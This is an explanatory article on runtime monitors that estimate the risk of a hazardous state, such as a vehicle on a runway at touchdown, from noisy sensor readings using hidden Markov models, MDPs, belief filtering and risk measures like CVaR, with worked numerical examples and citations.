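# Estimating the risk of a hazardous state from noisy sensor readings

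## What does the monitor see, and what must it work out?

Runtime monitoring is the part of computer science concerned with watching a system while it runs and raising an alarm when it gets into danger. A recurring example is an aircraft on final approach to a runway that a ground vehicle may cross. Software estimates the vehicle's position from the aircraft's camera, and sometimes the estimate is wrong. A second program, the monitor, does not steer the aircraft. It receives these estimates one after another and must use them to estimate how dangerous it is to continue the landing, early enough for the aircraft to abort. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) developed a theory for this case in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, and Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) returned to it in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* to study how to learn the probabilities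 from data.

Besides airports, Junges and colleagues ran their programs on a robot that may drain its battery between charging stations, and on a robot that may collide with another robot whose intended direction the monitor cannot observe. In each case the danger depends on something that no sensor measures exactly.

Model checking, an older method, examines every possible run of a model before anyone relies on the system, while runtime verification follows a single run as it happens. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that gives one of three verdicts after each step: the required property holds, it fails, or the observations so far leave the question open. With a noisy camera, the question would always stay open, because the camera may report a vehicle when the runway is empty, or an empty runway when a vehicle is on it. A useful monitor must instead estimate the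 probability that a vehicle is on the runway.

### States, readings and traces

A *state* is the true situation of the system at one moment. For Junges and colleagues, it combines the position of the vehicle (to the right of the runway, in the middle, or to the left) with the distance of the aircraft, which they divide into three zones. In the hazardous state, the vehicle is in the middle and the aircraft is in the nearest zone. The monitor has no access to the state. It receives an *observation*, or reading, which is what the sensor reports at one moment. The sequence of readings so far is the *trace*. Junges and colleagues give the example "right, right, middle" and ask how risky it is to land after that trace.

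Skurka and colleagues call the sequence of true states a *path*. The distinction between path and trace matters because neither determines the other. A vehicle that takes the same path twice can produce two different traces, since the camera errs at random, and one trace usually fits several paths. Formally, a monitor is a function that takes a trace and returns a number, which in their case is between 0 and 1.

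### A runway with two states

Two states are enough to work through the ideas by hand. The vehicle is either clear of the runway or on it, and we call the second state "blocked". Time advances in scans, with one reading per scan. The vehicle is clear at scan 0, and the monitor starts with that information. The next state depends partly on whether the driver waits or goes.

| Present state | Probability of "clear" at the next scan | Probability of "blocked" at the next scan |
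|---|---|---|
| Clear, driver waits | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clear, driver goes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocked | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Waiting does not reduce the chance of entry to zero, since a driver who means to hold short may still roll over the line. The camera reports "blocked" with probability 0.8 when the runway is blocked and 0.1 when it is clear. The trace consists of two "blocked" readings, at scans 1 and 2, and touchdown comes at scan 4. All these numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and describe no actual airport or camera.

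The model is crude in four ways. A vehicle that has crossed counts as clear again and may come back. A fixed countdown to touchdown replaces the aircraft's position. The camera is equally accurate at every distance, whereas in the model of Junges and colleagues its errors become much rarer as the aircraft gets close. Finally, a vehicle's chance of staying on the runway doesn't depend on how long it has been there. A truck that has just rolled onto the runway and a truck that stalled there three scans ago both have probability 0.6 of still being there at the next scan, and the average stay is 1/0.4 = 2.5 scans. This is called the Markov property, and it keeps the calculations short.

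### Why one reading is not enough

Suppose the monitor had only the first "blocked" reading. Either a vehicle is there and the camera is right, or the runway is clear and the camera is wrong, as it is one time in ten. Which is more likely depends on how often vehicles enter the runway. If they hardly ever do, most "blocked" readings are mistakes, even from a decent camera, because it takes far more readings of a clear runway than of an occupied one.

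A second reading helps because a mistake is unlikely to happen twice in a row. The camera gives two "blocked" readings with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the runway is clear at both scans, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the vehicle is there both times. The same multiplication gives the probability of any trace along any path. In the table, each row is a possible path over scans 1 and 2, and each column gives the probability that the camera produces that trace along the path.

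| True states at scans 1 and 2 | Trace "blocked, blocked" | Trace "clear, blocked" | Trace "blocked, clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| clear, blocked | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| blocked, clear | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| blocked, blocked | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last two columns contain the same two readings in opposite order. After "clear, blocked", the best-fitting path is that the vehicle has just entered the runway and is there now. After "blocked, clear", it is that the vehicle was there and has left. A program that only counted "blocked" readings would treat the two cases alike. The order matters because a vehicle on the runway leaves with probability 0.4 at every scan, so an older reading is weaker evidence about the current state.

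To get the probability of each path, the monitor must use Bayes' rule to combine these figures with how likely each path was before any reading came in.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives an even simpler case, in which a car's sensor detects a dry road but returns the same reading, "icy", on an icy patch and off the road. For drives of up to three readings, and with the paper's alarm limit, the correct monitor stays silent after one "icy" reading and raises the alarm after two in a row, because a car that has been on ice for a while is more likely to have slid off.

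This multiplication assumes that the camera's errors at successive scans are independent given the true state. Low sun or a dirty lens could make the camera repeat the same mistake scan after scan, and then a second "blocked" reading would add very little to the first. Junges and colleagues allow for such repeated errors by modelling the sensor separately and combining that model with the model of the vehicle and aircraft. In one of their airport test cases, the sensor switches randomly between two internal states.

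### Chance and choice

If the driver always waits, the "driver goes" row of the table of moves is never used, and the remaining rows define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, with known probabilities. Adding the camera makes it a *hidden Markov model*, or HMM. An HMM consists of a finite set of states, a probability for each state at the start, a probability for each move from one state to another, a finite set of possible observations, and, for each state, a probability for each observation. The runway with a driver who always goes is also an HMM, with a probability of 0.5 where the first model has 0.1.

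If both rows stay in the model and nothing settles which one applies, the model becomes a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Each state of an MDP has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define a Markov chain as the special case with a single action in every state. They illustrate the general case with a children's board game. A die with known probabilities decides most of each round, but when it shows the basket the player may pick any fruit, and the model assigns no probability to that choice.

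A *scheduler* is a rule that makes every such choice; Volk and colleagues treat "policy" and "strategy" as synonyms. "Always wait" is a scheduler for the runway, and so is "wait at first, then go". A scheduler's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far, and they may be random. Once the scheduler is fixed, only chance determines what the system does, and every path has a definite probability. For example, the path on which the vehicle stays clear at both scans 1 and 2 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the driver always waits, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the driver always goes, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the driver waits once and then goes.

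Replacing the driver's choice with a probability would turn the model back into an ordinary HMM, but the probability would be a guess. If the driver is assumed equally likely to wait or go, a clear vehicle enters with probability 0.3 at each scan, which is too low if this driver happens to be one who goes. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) gives unknown operating environments, user actions and concurrent processes as examples of open choice, while probabilities come from deliberate randomisation or from things like component failure rates. A camera's error rate belongs with the probabilities because somebody can measure it, whereas a particular driver's intention on a particular night does not.

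Leaving the choice open also has a drawback. Bollig points out that a model with open choices may include runs that could never occur in reality, and a monitor that allows for all of them may warn about driver behaviour that never happens. How much weight to give this is a matter of judgement, but an accident at LaGuardia Airport in New York is a reason for caution in ruling behaviour out. On 22 March 2026 a landing passenger jet hit a fire truck on the runway, and both pilots died, according to *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The controller had cleared the truck to cross, but it began to move while the lights that tell crossing traffic to stop were still on, according to AP's *Firefighter heard ‘stop, stop’ before LaGuardia jet crash*, which draws on the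 agency's report. A firefighter in the truck heard the controller call "stop, stop, stop" and did not know whom the call was for. A model in which vehicles always obey the lights would not have included a truck crossing while they were on.

### Watching is a different problem from planning

A *belief* is a probability for each possible state, given the trace. On the small runway it reduces to one number, the probability that the runway is blocked, which starts at zero and changes with each reading. Beliefs are also used in *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, which are MDPs whose states can be seen only through observations. Planners in robotics and operations research often use POMDPs, and their work is easy to confuse with monitoring. The confusion is greater because Junges and colleagues include observations in their definition of an MDP. Their MDP therefore has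 the same states, actions, moves and readings as a POMDP, but they ask a different question about it than planners do.

If a computer in the tower steered the truck instead of a driver, using the same camera, the problem would be a POMDP in the usual sense. The computer would look for the scheduler that best serves a goal, such as getting the truck across quickly without meeting an aircraft. Because it sends the "wait" and "go" commands, it would have a record of which row of the table applied between one scan and the next. After each command and reading, it would have exactly one belief. It could even hold the truck back for a scan just to get another reading.

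If a human drives the truck again and the monitor on the aircraft only watches, the states and the numbers stay the same. But the monitor has no record of whether the driver waited or went, so it cannot determine whether to use 0.1 or 0.5 between scans 0 and 1. The same uncertainty returns at the next scan if the vehicle is still clear. Each possible scheduler leads to its own belief, so a single trace leaves the monitor with a set of beliefs. Looking for a best scheduler would not help, because the monitor does not control the driver. Junges and colleagues take the cautious approach of finding the highest risk possible under any scheduler.

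The two problems also differ in what information a scheduler may use. The tower computer can base its commands only on its readings and its own past commands, whereas the driver can look out of the window. Junges and colleagues therefore let the scheduler depend on the true path, including everything the camera got wrong, so its choices may depend on facts that the monitor never receives. They note that this can be described as a special case of a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which several players act with different information, but that automatic methods for such general games were lacking when they wrote.

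## How is the danger of a state turned into a number?

A monitor needs a danger rating for each state before it can rate a trace. Junges and colleagues provide these ratings with a *state-risk function*, which assigns each state a non-negative number. The *trace risk* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief that the system is in each state. When the model leaves choices open, the trace risk is the largest such average over all schedulers.

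Any function that assigns each state a number for its danger will do. Junges and colleagues suggest the probability that the aircraft hits the vehicle within a given number of steps, or the expected time until the other side of the runway is reached. Whoever builds the monitor chooses the function, and a trace that is alarming under one function may be harmless under another. The units don't matter, since dividing every state risk and the alarm limit by the same number leaves the alarms unchanged. State risks don't depend on the sensor readings, so a computer can calculate them before the flight.

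### Danger now

The simplest function gives 1 to dangerous states and 0 to all others. The trace risk is then the probability of being in a dangerous state now. Van der Maas and Junges use this function for their icy road, where only the state "off the road" has risk 1. After the trace "dry, icy" the trace risk is 1/10, and after "dry, icy, icy" it is 13/22, or about 0.59, which is above the alarm limit of 0.25.

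On the small runway, this function would give 1 to "blocked" and 0 to "clear". For a landing, a better state risk is the probability that the vehicle will be on the runway at touchdown, which is at scan 4. At scan 2, the vehicle still has time to enter or leave the runway.

### Working backwards from touchdown

The calculation starts at touchdown, where the risk is 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "clear", and moves back one scan at a time. Each state's risk is the average of the risks one scan later, weighted by the probability of moving to each state.

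Suppose a driver always waits. One scan before touchdown, the table of moves gives a risk of 0.6 from "blocked" and 0.1 from "clear". Two scans before touchdown, a vehicle on the runway stays with probability 0.6 or leaves with probability 0.4, so the risk from "blocked" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. The risk from "clear" is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

If the driver can either go or wait, the computer evaluates both rows at each scan and keeps the larger result. One scan before touchdown, going gives 0.5 and waiting gives 0.1, so "clear" gets 0.5. Two scans before touchdown, going gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 and waiting gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, so "clear" gets 0.55. "Blocked" gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56.

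| Scans to touchdown | Always waits, from "blocked" | Always waits, from "clear" | Worst case, from "blocked" | Worst case, from "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 0.556 | 0.555 |

To look 20 scans ahead on this runway, the method makes 20 passes over a table with two entries instead of listing about a million paths.

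### How far ahead to look

The present state has less effect on the risk at later scans. With a driver who always waits, the gap between the risks for "blocked" and "clear" halves with each extra scan, and both risks approach 0.2, the long-run share of time such a vehicle spends on the runway. In the worst case, the gap shrinks tenfold with each extra scan, and both risks approach 5/9.

This limits how much any sensor can help. Two scans before touchdown, the worst-case trace risk is between 0.55 and 0.56 whatever the camera reading, and a perfect camera would not help. An alarm limit of 0.5 would then abort every landing, and a limit of 0.6 would abort none. If the driver is sure to wait, the trace risk can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, so the readings matter a good deal. A shorter horizon makes the readings more informative but leaves less time to act on them.

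*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) distinguishes a quantity measured exactly at the horizon, step *k*, from the probability that something happens at any time within *k* steps. The touchdown risk is of the first kind. The second kind suits failures that do harm whenever they occur, such as the empty battery in one of the robot test cases of Junges and colleagues.

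*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) sets out the standard backward algorithm for the second kind. It differs from the touchdown calculation only in keeping a failure state's value at 1 in every pass, because a later recovery does not undo the failure. A single run to horizon *n* also gives the answers for all shorter horizons. On the runway, the probability that a vehicle enters from "clear" within two scans is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the driver always waits and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the driver always goes. The corresponding touchdown risks are lower, at 0.15 and 0.55, because some vehicles enter and leave before touchdown.

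The two kinds agree when the state includes the aircraft's distance, as it does in the model of Junges and colleagues. If the only failure state is "blocked, with no scans left", the probability of reaching it within two scans is again 0.40 or 0.15.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), a planning method that uses neural networks to estimate the probability of failure, takes a shortcut for the same calculation. It combines an immediate failure probability *p* and a later one *p′* into *p* + (1 − *p*)*p′*, which assumes that the two failures are independent. This assumption is wrong in the runway example. For a waiting driver, the vehicle is on the runway with probability 0.1 at the next scan and 0.15 at the one after, so the shortcut gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235. The correct probability that the vehicle is there during at least one of the scans is 0.19. The shortcut's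 result is too high because a vehicle that enters tends to stay, which makes it more likely to be there at both scans than if the two events were independent. The backward calculation avoids the error by using the probability of entering from "clear" in its second term.

Without a horizon, the runway model is useless because every state has the same risk. A waiting driver's vehicle enters within 10 scans with probability 0.65, within 50 scans with probability 0.995, and eventually with probability 1. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) splits the probability of ever failing into the probability of failing within *k* steps and the probability of failing only after that, which a finite horizon ignores.

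### Counting severity

A probability of failure does not reflect how severe the failure would be. Skurka and colleagues define risk as the probability of breaking a safety rule within a horizon. They note in a footnote that risk usually means probability times impact, and that their definition could be extended to include impact. The backward calculation would stay almost the same, except that it would start from impact values instead of ones and zeros, and each pass would produce an expected impact. If every collision has an impact of 100, the runway risks become 40 and 15, which only rescales them. Including impact matters only when failures differ in severity, for example when the vehicle may be a baggage tug or a loaded fuel tanker.

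Costs can also build up along the way, and each pass then adds the cost of the state just entered. If the driver always waits and every scan with a vehicle on the runway costs 1, the expected cost over the next two scans is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 from "blocked" and 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 from "clear". Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a similar expected total in a requirement for a robot, which should enter a hazardous place at most 1.5 times on average over 20 steps.

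### Rules that depend on the whole path

Some rules depend on more than the present state. Suppose that no vehicle may stay on the runway for two scans in a row. The state "blocked" is the same whether the vehicle has just arrived or was already there at the last scan, so no state-risk function on the two-state model can express the rule.

Adding the missing memory to the state solves this. Here "blocked" splits into "just entered" and "stayed", and "stayed" counts as a failure. The backward calculation then works as before. If the driver always waits, the probability of breaking the rule within two scans is 0.6 from "just entered" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 from "clear".

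In general, the memory is an automaton, a small machine that follows the path and records its progress through the rule. Each combined state pairs a state of the system with a state of the automaton. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) calls this product construction the de facto standard for such rules. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the work it takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, though only polynomially with the size of the model.

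Risk can also depend on a running total, such as the energy a robot has used so far. The usual way to check whether that total will stay within a budget of *n* units is to add a counter to the state, which can make the model up to *n* times as large. Hahn and Hartmanns developed three algorithms that give the same answers without the counter.

### When an average hides a catastrophe

Suppose one situation has a 0.4 probability of hitting a tug, at a cost of 1, and another has a 0.004 probability of hitting a fuel tanker, at a cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.4 in both, so a monitor that compares expected cost with a limit will treat them alike, although most people would not.

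In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) object to judging risk by the average outcome, since a passenger may not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. A designer can raise the penalty for a crash until the car behaves well, but they warn that this can become "cost function hacking". They also reject judging by the worst possible outcome, because a car that must never crash would never drive.

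One proposal is to limit the probability of a bad outcome directly, which engineers call a *chance constraint*. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) compares a plan that pays 10,000 with probability 1/100 with one that pays 100 with probability 99/100. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99, but nearly always pays nothing. Chatterjee and colleagues set a minimum payoff and a limit on the probability of falling below it, then look for the plan with the highest average payoff that stays within that limit. Moss and colleagues also constrain failures, so that a designer can state a target failure probability instead of tuning penalties. If the target is too strict, there may be no action that meets it, so their algorithm adjusts the limit as it searches.

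For a danger that either happens or doesn't, limiting the average is the same as setting a chance constraint. As Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of risk measures for robots, the probability of an event is the average of a function that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A monitor that uses the probability of collision as its state risk and compares the trace risk with a limit is therefore already applying a chance constraint. The objection to averages applies when the possible harms differ in severity.

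Chance constraints also have a limitation, because they count whether a cost crosses a threshold but not by how much. A rule that allows costs above 50 with probability at most 0.001 would reject the tanker and accept the tug, and the result would be the same if the tanker's cost were 1,000 instead of 100. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, distinguishes the tug from the tanker and also rises with the tanker's cost. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, with α chosen in advance. For the worst 1% of cases, the tug's CVaR is 1 and the tanker's is 0.004 × 100 / 0.01 = 40. At a tanker cost of 1,000 it would be 400. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and smaller values of α are more cautious.

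Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to the belief, so that a planner judges each action by the worst fraction of the states it might be in. Suppose that two scans before touchdown the monitor assigns probability 0.05 to the runway being blocked, and that the driver always waits. The ordinary trace risk is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1625. The worst tenth of the belief is half "blocked" and half "clear", so its CVaR is 0.275. Once the probability of "blocked" reaches 0.1, the CVaR stays at 0.40, so it is the same for a faint suspicion as for near certainty.

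In their simulated chase, entering a danger zone gave a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. A standard planner spent about 4 steps per run in such zones, and the same planner with CVaR at α = 0.1 spent 0.04. The rewards were chosen so that the average would hide the danger, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. An earlier method by the same two researchers, which applies CVaR to future beliefs instead of the present one, did about as well, with 0.02 steps. In a task where a robot had to push an object past an obstacle, the new method cut collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the robot reached its goal in only 33% of runs, down from 64%.

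The main argument for the average is computational. The average is linear in the belief, so a belief halfway between two others has a risk halfway between theirs. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes how the operations researcher Edward Sondik used this kind of structure to compute exact finite-horizon plans. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) explains that many planning algorithms fail when rewards are not linear in the belief, but that planners that search ahead from the current belief have no extra difficulty. Pariente and Indelman likewise keep existing planners and change only the cost calculation.

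Linearity is a convenience for a monitor with a single belief, but it matters more when the driver's choices are open and the monitor has a set of beliefs. Junges and colleagues show that the largest average always occurs at a corner of that set, so the monitor can ignore the interior. The largest CVaR, however, can occur in the interior. Suppose the state certainly has risk 0.5 at one corner, and at another has risk 1 with probability 0.05 and risk 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.5 at both corners but 0.625 halfway between them, so a monitor that checked only the corners would underestimate the danger.

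## How do noisy readings become a probability of danger?

If the driver always waits, the runway model has no choices left, so each trace determines exactly one belief for the monitor. *Forward filtering* updates that belief with each new reading, moving forwards in time, whereas state risks are calculated backwards from touchdown.

### Predict, weight, rescale

At each scan, the monitor updates its previous probability for each state in three steps. First, it predicts where the vehicle is now from those probabilities and the table of moves, without using the new reading. The predicted probability of "blocked" is the chance that the vehicle was on the runway and stayed, plus the chance that the runway was clear and the vehicle entered. Second, the monitor multiplies each state's predicted probability by the chance that the camera would give this reading in that state. Third, it divides each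 product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, with *b* for the old belief and *z* for the new reading, the new probability of a state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = O(*z* | *s*′) × Σ *b*(*s*) P(*s* → *s*′) / N

Σ sums over all old states *s*. P(*s* → *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to the new state *s*′, O(*z* | *s*′) is the probability of the reading *z* in the new state, and N scales the new probabilities to add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the two "blocked" readings.

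| Step | Blocked | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Scan 0, known start | 0 | 1 |
| Scan 1, predict | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Scan 1, weight by 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Scan 1, rescale | 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 |
| Scan 2, predict | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| Scan 2, weight by 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.066 |
| Scan 2, rescale | 0.80 | 0.20 |

### Why one alarm settles so little

When a camera that is right eight or nine times out of ten reports a vehicle, the monitor still calculates that the runway is slightly more likely to be clear than blocked. Before the reading, the odds of "blocked" against "clear" are 1 to 9. The camera reports a vehicle with probability 0.8 when one is present and 0.1 when none is, so the reading multiplies the odds by 8 and brings them to 8 to 9.

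A camera that never missed a vehicle would raise the belief only from 0.47 to 0.53, whereas cutting the false reports from one in ten to one in a hundred would raise it to 0.90. The entry rate matters just as much. If vehicles entered with probability 0.01 per scan instead of 0.1, the original camera's first "blocked" reading would leave the belief at 0.07. The monitor therefore depends on an estimated entry rate, and Skurka and colleagues study monitors for cases where that estimate is uncertain.

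The second reading also multiplies the odds by 8, but it starts from higher odds, about 1 to 2. Those odds would have been nearly even if the vehicle could not have left since the first reading. The chance that it leaves between readings also limits how high the belief can rise. Further "blocked" readings raise the belief to 0.89 and then 0.91, where it stays however many follow.

Junges and colleagues work through their own airport example in the same way. In the middle distance zone, the vehicle is equally likely to be at the right of the runway or on it. The camera reports "middle" with probability 1/3 if the vehicle is at the right and 3/4 if it is on the runway. After one such report, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is 9/13, or 0.69. When the aircraft reaches the nearest zone, where the camera rarely errs, a single report of "left" cuts that probability to 0.0001.

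### From belief to trace risk

Two scans before touchdown, the state risk for a waiting driver is 0.40 from "blocked" and 0.15 from "clear". Weighting these risks by the belief after two "blocked" readings gives a trace risk of 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15, or about 0.35. The table below shows the trace risk for every possible pair of readings.

| Trace | Probability of the trace | Belief in "blocked" at scan 2 | Trace risk |
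|---|---|---|---|
| blocked, blocked | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| clear, blocked | 0.148 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| blocked, clear | 0.113 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| clear, clear | 0.682 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

A monitor without a camera would always report a risk of 0.1875, which is also the average of the four trace risks, weighted by the probability of each trace. The camera lets the monitor distinguish riskier landings from safer ones, but it doesn't change the average risk.

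Like the backward calculation, filtering doesn't need to list the paths. The state risk depends only on where a path ends, so the monitor can add up the probabilities of all paths that end in the same state and store only the total. Junges and colleagues prove that, in every model without open choices, the result equals the average over all paths.

### The cost of a reading

The prediction step uses each possible move once, and the other two steps use each state once or twice, so the work per reading is roughly proportional to the number of moves in the model. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) give the computation for a trace of *T* readings and a model of *N* states as proportional to *N*²*T*, which assumes that any state can follow any other. Real models are sparser. One airport model tested by Junges and colleagues has 20,910 states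 and 114,143 possible moves, compared with 437 million pairs of states. The work per reading does not grow as the trace gets longer, because the belief replaces the whole history.

The numbers get longer with each reading if the monitor uses exact fractions. Repeated "blocked" readings give beliefs of 8/17, 456/569, 22,792/25,633 and 1,116,744/1,233,481. These fractions don't simplify, and after 500 readings the denominator has more than 800 digits. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of digits grows at most linearly with the length of the trace. To avoid this growth, they suggest using fixed-precision numbers that are always rounded up. The resulting error grows over time, but it can only make the monitor too cautious.

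Standard floating-point arithmetic is enough for many uses if the monitor rescales its probabilities as it goes. Stoller and colleagues state the algorithm without rescaling, so it keeps the joint probability of the state and the whole trace. In the runway example, that probability roughly halves with each "blocked" reading. After about 1,000 such readings it drops below 10⁻³⁰⁸, where the arithmetic starts to lose precision.

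### Following only the most likely path

Some monitors keep one path instead of a belief. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee, 2019) describes Prevent, a tool that learns an HMM from recorded runs. Before the system starts, Prevent fills a table with the probability that the system will satisfy or violate a given rule, for every state and every number of remaining steps. During the run, it only has to estimate the state and look up the entry. Babaee gives two ways to estimate the state. One computes the full belief, and the other uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the path that best explains the trace and takes the state at its end. The Viterbi update is like the filter's, except that it keeps the largest product instead of adding the products.

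On the runway, this can hide a vehicle. Suppose the camera reports "clear" and then "blocked". Each figure below is a path's probability multiplied by the chance that the path produces these readings.

| Path over scans 1 and 2 | Joint probability with the trace "clear, blocked" |
|---|---|
| clear, clear | 0.0729 |
| clear, blocked | 0.0648 |
| blocked, blocked | 0.0096 |
| blocked, clear | 0.0008 |

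Although the best single path ends with a clear runway, the runway is slightly more likely to be blocked, because the two paths that end with a vehicle on it together have 0.0744, against 0.0737 for the other two. A monitor that follows only the best path reports a touchdown risk of 0.15, but the correct figure is 0.28. If state risk were 1 when a vehicle is on the runway now and 0 otherwise, the monitor would report 0 instead of 0.50.

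The monitor can also overestimate the risk. After two "blocked" readings the best path ends in "blocked", and the monitor reports 0.40 instead of 0.35. Its underestimates become worse when the model describes the danger in more detail. Suppose the model also records which third of the runway's width the vehicle occupies, that a vehicle on the runway is equally likely to be in any third at each scan, and that the camera does not distinguish them. This detail does not change the danger, but after two "blocked" readings it splits the path "blocked, blocked", with a joint probability of 0.0384, into nine paths of 0.0043 each. The best path is now "clear, clear", with 0.0081, so the monitor reports a clear runway and a risk of 0.15, although the probability that the runway is blocked, given these readings, is 0.80. The filter gives the same answer with or without the extra detail.

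Babaee presents the single path as a faster approximation. It is faster than a version that reruns a complete pass over the trace for each state, which takes computation proportional to *M*³*n* for *M* states and *n* readings. A filter that keeps its belief from the last reading avoids those reruns and needs about as much computation as the Viterbi update, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the path. Both methods give the same states in Babaee's worked example, a die simulated by coin flips, but the example could not have shown a difference because its traces leave only one possible state at each step.

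The best path is useful for estimating what most probably happened. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, separate this from estimating the system's current state, and give each its own rules of calculation. In their example, a Mars rover receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover acts on its own, each message is a harmless ping with probability 0.9 and otherwise a command to stop or change speed. If seven messages in a row are lost, the most likely sequence is seven pings, but its probability is only 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the rover more likely than not missed a command.

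### When readings go missing

When a reading is lost, the monitor still predicts but skips the weighting. If the camera reports "blocked" at scan 1 and nothing at scan 2, the belief falls from 0.47 to 0.34. Skipping the prediction too would leave it at 0.47, and treating the missing reading as "clear" would lower it to 0.10.

This use brought filtering into runtime verification. Stoller and colleagues took the forward algorithm from Rabiner's 1989 tutorial on speech recognition, where the hidden states belong to a model of speech and the readings are sounds. Recording every event slows software down, so monitors usually record only some events. Monitors at the time checked the incomplete record as if it were complete. Stoller and colleagues marked the gaps and ran the filter over pairs of states, one from the HMM and one from the automaton that tracks the rule. Across a gap, the filter moves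 the automaton on every event that could have happened, in proportion to the event's probability. If the length of the gap is unknown, the filter averages over the possible lengths.

Stoller and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated logs of a Mars rover, averaging 587 events each. The rule was that a success report must follow every command, with no failure report in between. They used half of the logs to learn the probabilities of a six-state HMM. In the other half, a program simulating limited monitoring deleted 47% of the events. They then sorted the test cases by estimated probability and compared the estimates in each group with the share of cases that actually obeyed the rule. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

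That is a good test of calibration, but the conditions were favorable. The same simulator produced the training and test logs. The program also received the number of events in each gap and, from the undeleted logs, the command each missing event belonged to, which Stoller and colleagues admit is generally unrealistic.

Their filter estimates whether a run has obeyed the rule. A sequel under the same title, *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* by Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, also estimates how likely each monitored object is to break its rule soon, and uses the result to allocate the limited recording effort.

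### States that vary continuously

A vehicle's position is continuous, so the belief becomes a curve and the sum in the prediction step becomes an integral. The result has a short formula only in special cases, such as linear motion with bell-shaped noise. *Particle filters* approximate the curve with a set of sample states. The program moves each sample at random according to the model, weights it by how likely the reading would be in that state, and then draws a new set in which heavily weighted samples appear more often.

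For the small runway, about 100 of 1,000 samples would enter at scan 1. A "blocked" reading would give them a total weight of 80, against 90 for the 900 that stayed clear, so about 470 of the 1,000 new samples would be on the runway, which matches 8/17. With only ten samples, however, there is a 35% chance that none enters. There is then no sample on the runway to receive more weight after a "blocked" reading, and the monitor reports a probability of zero. Rare hazards cause the same problem with larger numbers of samples. If a hazard has probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples includes it.

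Samples can also supply the risk estimate. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) runs each sample forward to the next reading with its own random disturbances. Because the runs are independent, their results give an upper bound on the chance of becoming unsafe. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the failure probability is below roughly 0.003 with 95% confidence, as long as the samples represent the belief well. The method also controls the system, and it assumes that a single new reading never pushes the belief into the unsafe range. This assumption can exclude the sudden rises in risk that matter most, since one reading on the runway lifts the belief in "blocked" from 0.10 to 0.47.

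### Barrier functions that take in observations

Another approach proves an upper bound on the risk instead of sampling. A *barrier function* assigns each state a non-negative number, which must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the number assigned to the starting state. For example, a robot on a walkway steps one metre left or right with equal probability, docks for good at position 0 and falls off at position 10. Its position divided by 10 is a barrier function, so from position 3 the chance of a fall is at most 0.3.

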